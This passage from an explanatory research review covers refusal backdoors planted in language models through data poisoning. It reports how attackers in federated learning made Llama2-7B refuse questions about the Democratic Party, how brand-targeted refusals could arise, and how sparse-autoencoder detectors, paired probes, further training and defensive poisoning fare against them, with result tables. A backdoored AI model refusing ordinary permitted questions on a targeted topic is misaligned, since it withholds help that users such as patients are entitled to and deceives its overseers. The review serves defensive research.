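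*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* reports better results for refusals that depend on a separate trigger. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into many simpler features. They ran the same prompts through a clean model and a copy backdoored to comply with harmful requests, and found the ten features that differed most. They trained a classifier on those features and tested it, without further training, on models with other backdoors, including one that caused refusals.

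The classifier's score measures how reliably it ranked a prompt with the trigger above one without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For refusal backdoors, it scored between 0.705 and 0.895 on five models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, but only 0.504 on Llama-3.1-8B. Even at the higher scores, the classifier would raise many false alarms in ordinary traffic, where almost every prompt is harmless.

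Behaviour tied to a subject may be harder to detect. The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B to associate the year 2027 with Israel, and it then favoured Israeli answers to unrelated questions dated 2027. The features that other backdoors shared neither responded strongly to these questions nor reliably controlled the behaviour. Only two features controlled it consistently, both specific to Hebrew text and Israel. Refusals about one brand of pump might likewise depend on features for that brand, though the shared features can still influence whether the model refuses.

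### Defences in federated learning

In federated learning, the server can examine the updates participants send but not their training data. Al Mamun and colleagues tested four defences that check these updates. Multi-Krum keeps the updates closest to most of the others, while FreqFed converts updates into frequency patterns and keeps the largest group. Mesas applies several statistical tests to find suspicious updates, and AlignIns looks for updates that point in an unusual direction.

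Two of the ten participants were malicious and tried to make Llama2-7B refuse questions about the Democratic Party. They poisoned their data in every test, and in half of the tests they also changed their training to give the false refusals extra weight. Each cell in the table gives the refusal rate for the Democratic Party, followed by the rate for other topics.

| Defence | Poisoned data only | Extra weight on refusals |
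|---|---|---|
| None | 95% / 13% | 98% / 2% |
| Multi-Krum | 92% / 11% | 96% / 2% |
| FreqFed | 94% / 10% | 97% / 3% |
| Mesas | 93% / 8.5% | 96% / 5% |
| AlignIns | 91% / 7% | 94% / 4% |

None of the defences came close to stopping the attack, although Al Mamun and colleagues found that existing defences stopped ordinary backdoors in the same setting. Filters for unusually large updates are poorly suited to this attack, because the updates that taught refusal were smaller than benign ones. AlignIns reduced refusals the most, by four percentage points, but the model's safety score also fell, from 92.5 to 88 with poisoned data alone and from 90 to 85 with the extra weight.

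The attackers' extra weighting also cut refusals on other topics from 13% to 2%, so users would be less likely to run into those refusals by accident. The server could still query the combined model after each round of training, and doing so requires no access to private data.

### Paired probes

Paired probes test for the attack directly by changing only the name in a question. Suppose a clinic writes 20 routine questions about insulin pumps and asks each one twice, first about the brand it supplies and then about a rival. The model refuses 14 questions about the clinic's brand and one about the rival, and it refuses that one for both brands. The other 13 are refused only for the clinic's brand. If the brand made no difference, all 13 refusals would fall on the same brand only about once in 4,000 tests.

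Asking the same question about both brands helps distinguish the attack from ordinary over-refusal. If the model refuses because the question mentions insulin doses, it should refuse for both brands. If the traces are visible, the clinic can also compare them to find where they diverge, such as where the model treats a question about tubing as a request for treatment advice.

A difference between brands does not prove an attack, because one pump may be subject to a safety recall, or its name may have a second meaning that a policy covers. The reviewer still has to check whether the specification gives a reason to treat the two questions differently.

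A first search needs only a few questions about each brand. Suppose an auditor asks ten questions about each of 1,000 brands and flags any brand with at least two refusals. If the model accidentally refuses 1% of harmless questions, the auditor would flag about four brands by chance. A brand whose questions the model refuses 70% of the time would almost certainly be flagged too. The auditor could then run paired probes on the flagged brands. The first search takes 10,000 questions, which a developer can easily automate.

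This search can miss a refusal that requires a separate trigger, such as one hospital's template, if the auditor doesn't include that trigger. Testing 1,000 brands with 100 possible triggers, at ten questions per combination, would take a million questions, and the list might still omit the right trigger. Some triggers, such as a writing style, are also hard to list.

A business can avoid much of this guesswork by testing with real requests. A hospital could take past questions about the pump, keep their templates and relevant patient details, and change only the brand. Some of these messages should contain the trigger, since the refusals have to reach real patients to do harm. The hospital would need to protect patients' privacy and include enough messages from each site and patient group, because a small sample could miss a rare trigger.

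### Further training

If the refusals came from an adapter, the surest remedy is to discard it and train another on checked data. If they came from training the model itself, the developer can return to a version saved before that training, if it can tell from its records when the poisoned data entered. Both remedies lose useful work, so a developer may prefer to repair the model.

Ordinary further training weakens the refusals without eliminating them. The Llama2-7B model that Al Mamun and colleagues poisoned still refused 19% to 27% of questions about its targets after further training on examples about cricket. The same might happen when someone customises a poisoned model without knowing about the attack. A developer who had identified the target could instead train the model on correct answers about it. This should work better, but Al Mamun and colleagues did not test it.

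Further training is also unlikely to help if the poisoned examples stay in the data. When Chaudhari and colleagues mixed new clean examples with their original poisoned dataset, the rate of planted recommendations rose from 81% to 83%.

### Defensive poisoning

Developers can also try to remove an unknown backdoor by planting harmless ones of their own. In *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, Kim and Lee (2026) added four meaningless triggers, such as "mn", to the training data and paired each with a string of random words. Training on this data led the model to represent the attacker's trigger and the new ones in partly similar ways. In one test, the new triggers sometimes caused the refusals the attacker had planted.

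Kim and Lee then trained the model to ignore their own triggers, expecting this to weaken the attacker's too. They used 128 clean examples, few enough for a person to check by hand, and minimised

*L* = CE(*x*, *y*) − *λ* log σ(π(*y* | *x*′)/π(*d* | *x*′)).

Here *x* is an ordinary instruction, *y* is its correct answer, *x*′ is the instruction with one of their triggers added, and *d* is the string of random words. π is the probability the model assigns to a response, and σ is the logistic function, which rises with its input. The first term, the cross-entropy, penalises wrong answers to ordinary instructions. The second term rewards the model for assigning a higher probability to the correct answer than to the random words when the trigger is present, and *λ*, set to 0.1, weights this term.

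In these tests, the attacker poisoned 20% of the 52,000 training examples, which is a heavy attack. The table shows how often two models refused without a valid reason when the attacker's trigger was present. It also includes two other defences. One trains the model further on the clean examples alone, and the other replaces half of the model's weights with those of a clean model before doing the same training.

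| Model and trigger | No defence | Clean training | Weights replaced | Defensive poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B, rare word | 87.6% | 87.6% | 69.3% | 1.8% |
| Llama2-7B, added sentence | 86.7% | 85.8% | 83.0% | 3.7% |
| Llama2-7B, sentence structure | 87.2% | 86.9% | 82.1% | 1.8% |
| Llama2-7B, GPT-4o's writing style | 87.0% | 50.5% | 27.5% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, rare word | 42.2% | 16.1% | 3.2% | 0.0% |
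| Qwen3-8B, added sentence | 85.8% | 83.0% | 4.1% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, sentence structure | 88.5% | 87.2% | 73.4% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, GPT-4o's writing style | 35.8% | 1.4% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Defensive poisoning gave the best results for removing induced refusals, but it also lowered accuracy on ordinary test instructions. An unpoisoned Qwen3-8B answered 90.4% of these instructions correctly. After defensive poisoning, the figure ranged from 76.6% to 88.9%, depending on the attack.

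The method can also be sensitive to the number of defensive triggers. In tests on the smaller Qwen3-1.7B with a backdoor that made the model abusive, four defensive triggers reduced the attack's success rate to 0.5% or less. With six, the rate was between 38.5% and 97.2%. Kim and Lee suggest that too many triggers may teach the model to respond strangely to anything unusual. A developer who did not know the attacker's trigger would find it hard to tell how many defensive triggers were safe to use.

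It is unclear how well defensive poisoning would work when the topic is the trigger. A model can ignore a stray word or an irrelevant sentence about a film and still answer the question, but it cannot answer a question about a brand of pump if it ignores the brand. Kim and Lee report a similar trend with a more natural trigger that could appear in a user's request. This is encouraging, but they did not test refusals on a whole topic.

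The developer also has to start the method while training on the poisoned dataset, so it would not help a clinic that downloads a finished model. *Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar approach to finished models, though its main tests do not cover induced refusals.

### The risk to genuine refusals

A repair that makes the model answer more questions about the pump might also make it answer requests it should refuse. Research on refusal directions and model weights suggests that wanted and unwanted refusals share some internal mechanisms. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* gives this overlap as the likely reason refusal backdoors were harder to suppress than other backdoors.

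In that study, the researchers tried to prevent backdoors by blocking five shared features during training. On Qwen3-8B, this reduced the success rate of a backdoor for harmful compliance from 95% to 3%, and the success rate of a backdoor that produced a fixed threatening message from 100% to 0%. Blocking the features was less effective against refusal backdoors.

Suppressing features in a finished model gave a more promising result. When the researchers suppressed one shared feature in Qwen3-8B, the model stopped refusing harmless requests that contained the trigger. In a copy with a backdoor for harmful compliance, suppressing the same feature reduced harmful answers by 89%. If the feature only represented refusal, suppressing it should not have made the second model safer. The researchers think the shared features switch the model into whatever behaviour the attacker has taught, so it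 may be possible to turn off false refusals without affecting genuine ones.

However, they counted a refusal as removed whenever the model did not explicitly refuse, so a useless or garbled answer could count as a success. They also used MMLU, a multiple-choice test, to check that blocking the features during training preserved the models' general knowledge, but a model could score well on that test and still answer dangerous requests.

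One of Kim and Lee's results suggests that a repair can remove more than the attacker's refusals. An unpoisoned Llama2-7B refused 33% of the instructions that they had rewritten to fit the sentence-structure trigger, perhaps because the rewriting made some of them hard to understand. After defensive poisoning, the attacked model refused only 1.8%. Fewer refusals are an improvement for harmless instructions, but Kim and Lee's main tests do not show whether the model also became more willing to answer harmful ones.

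A developer repairing the pump assistant should therefore test both harmless and harmful requests. The assistant should explain how often to change the tubing on the targeted brand, but still refuse to help someone tamper with another person's pump, whatever its brand. Including both kinds of request in the repair data would teach the model to base refusals on what the user wants to do.

In López-Ávila and colleagues' work on political persuasion, the harmless counterparts that made the model's refusals more precise also lowered its refusal rate for harmful requests by about four percentage points, which gives some idea of the likely trade-off. A developer might accept that drop for political slogans but not for requests to tamper with a medical device.
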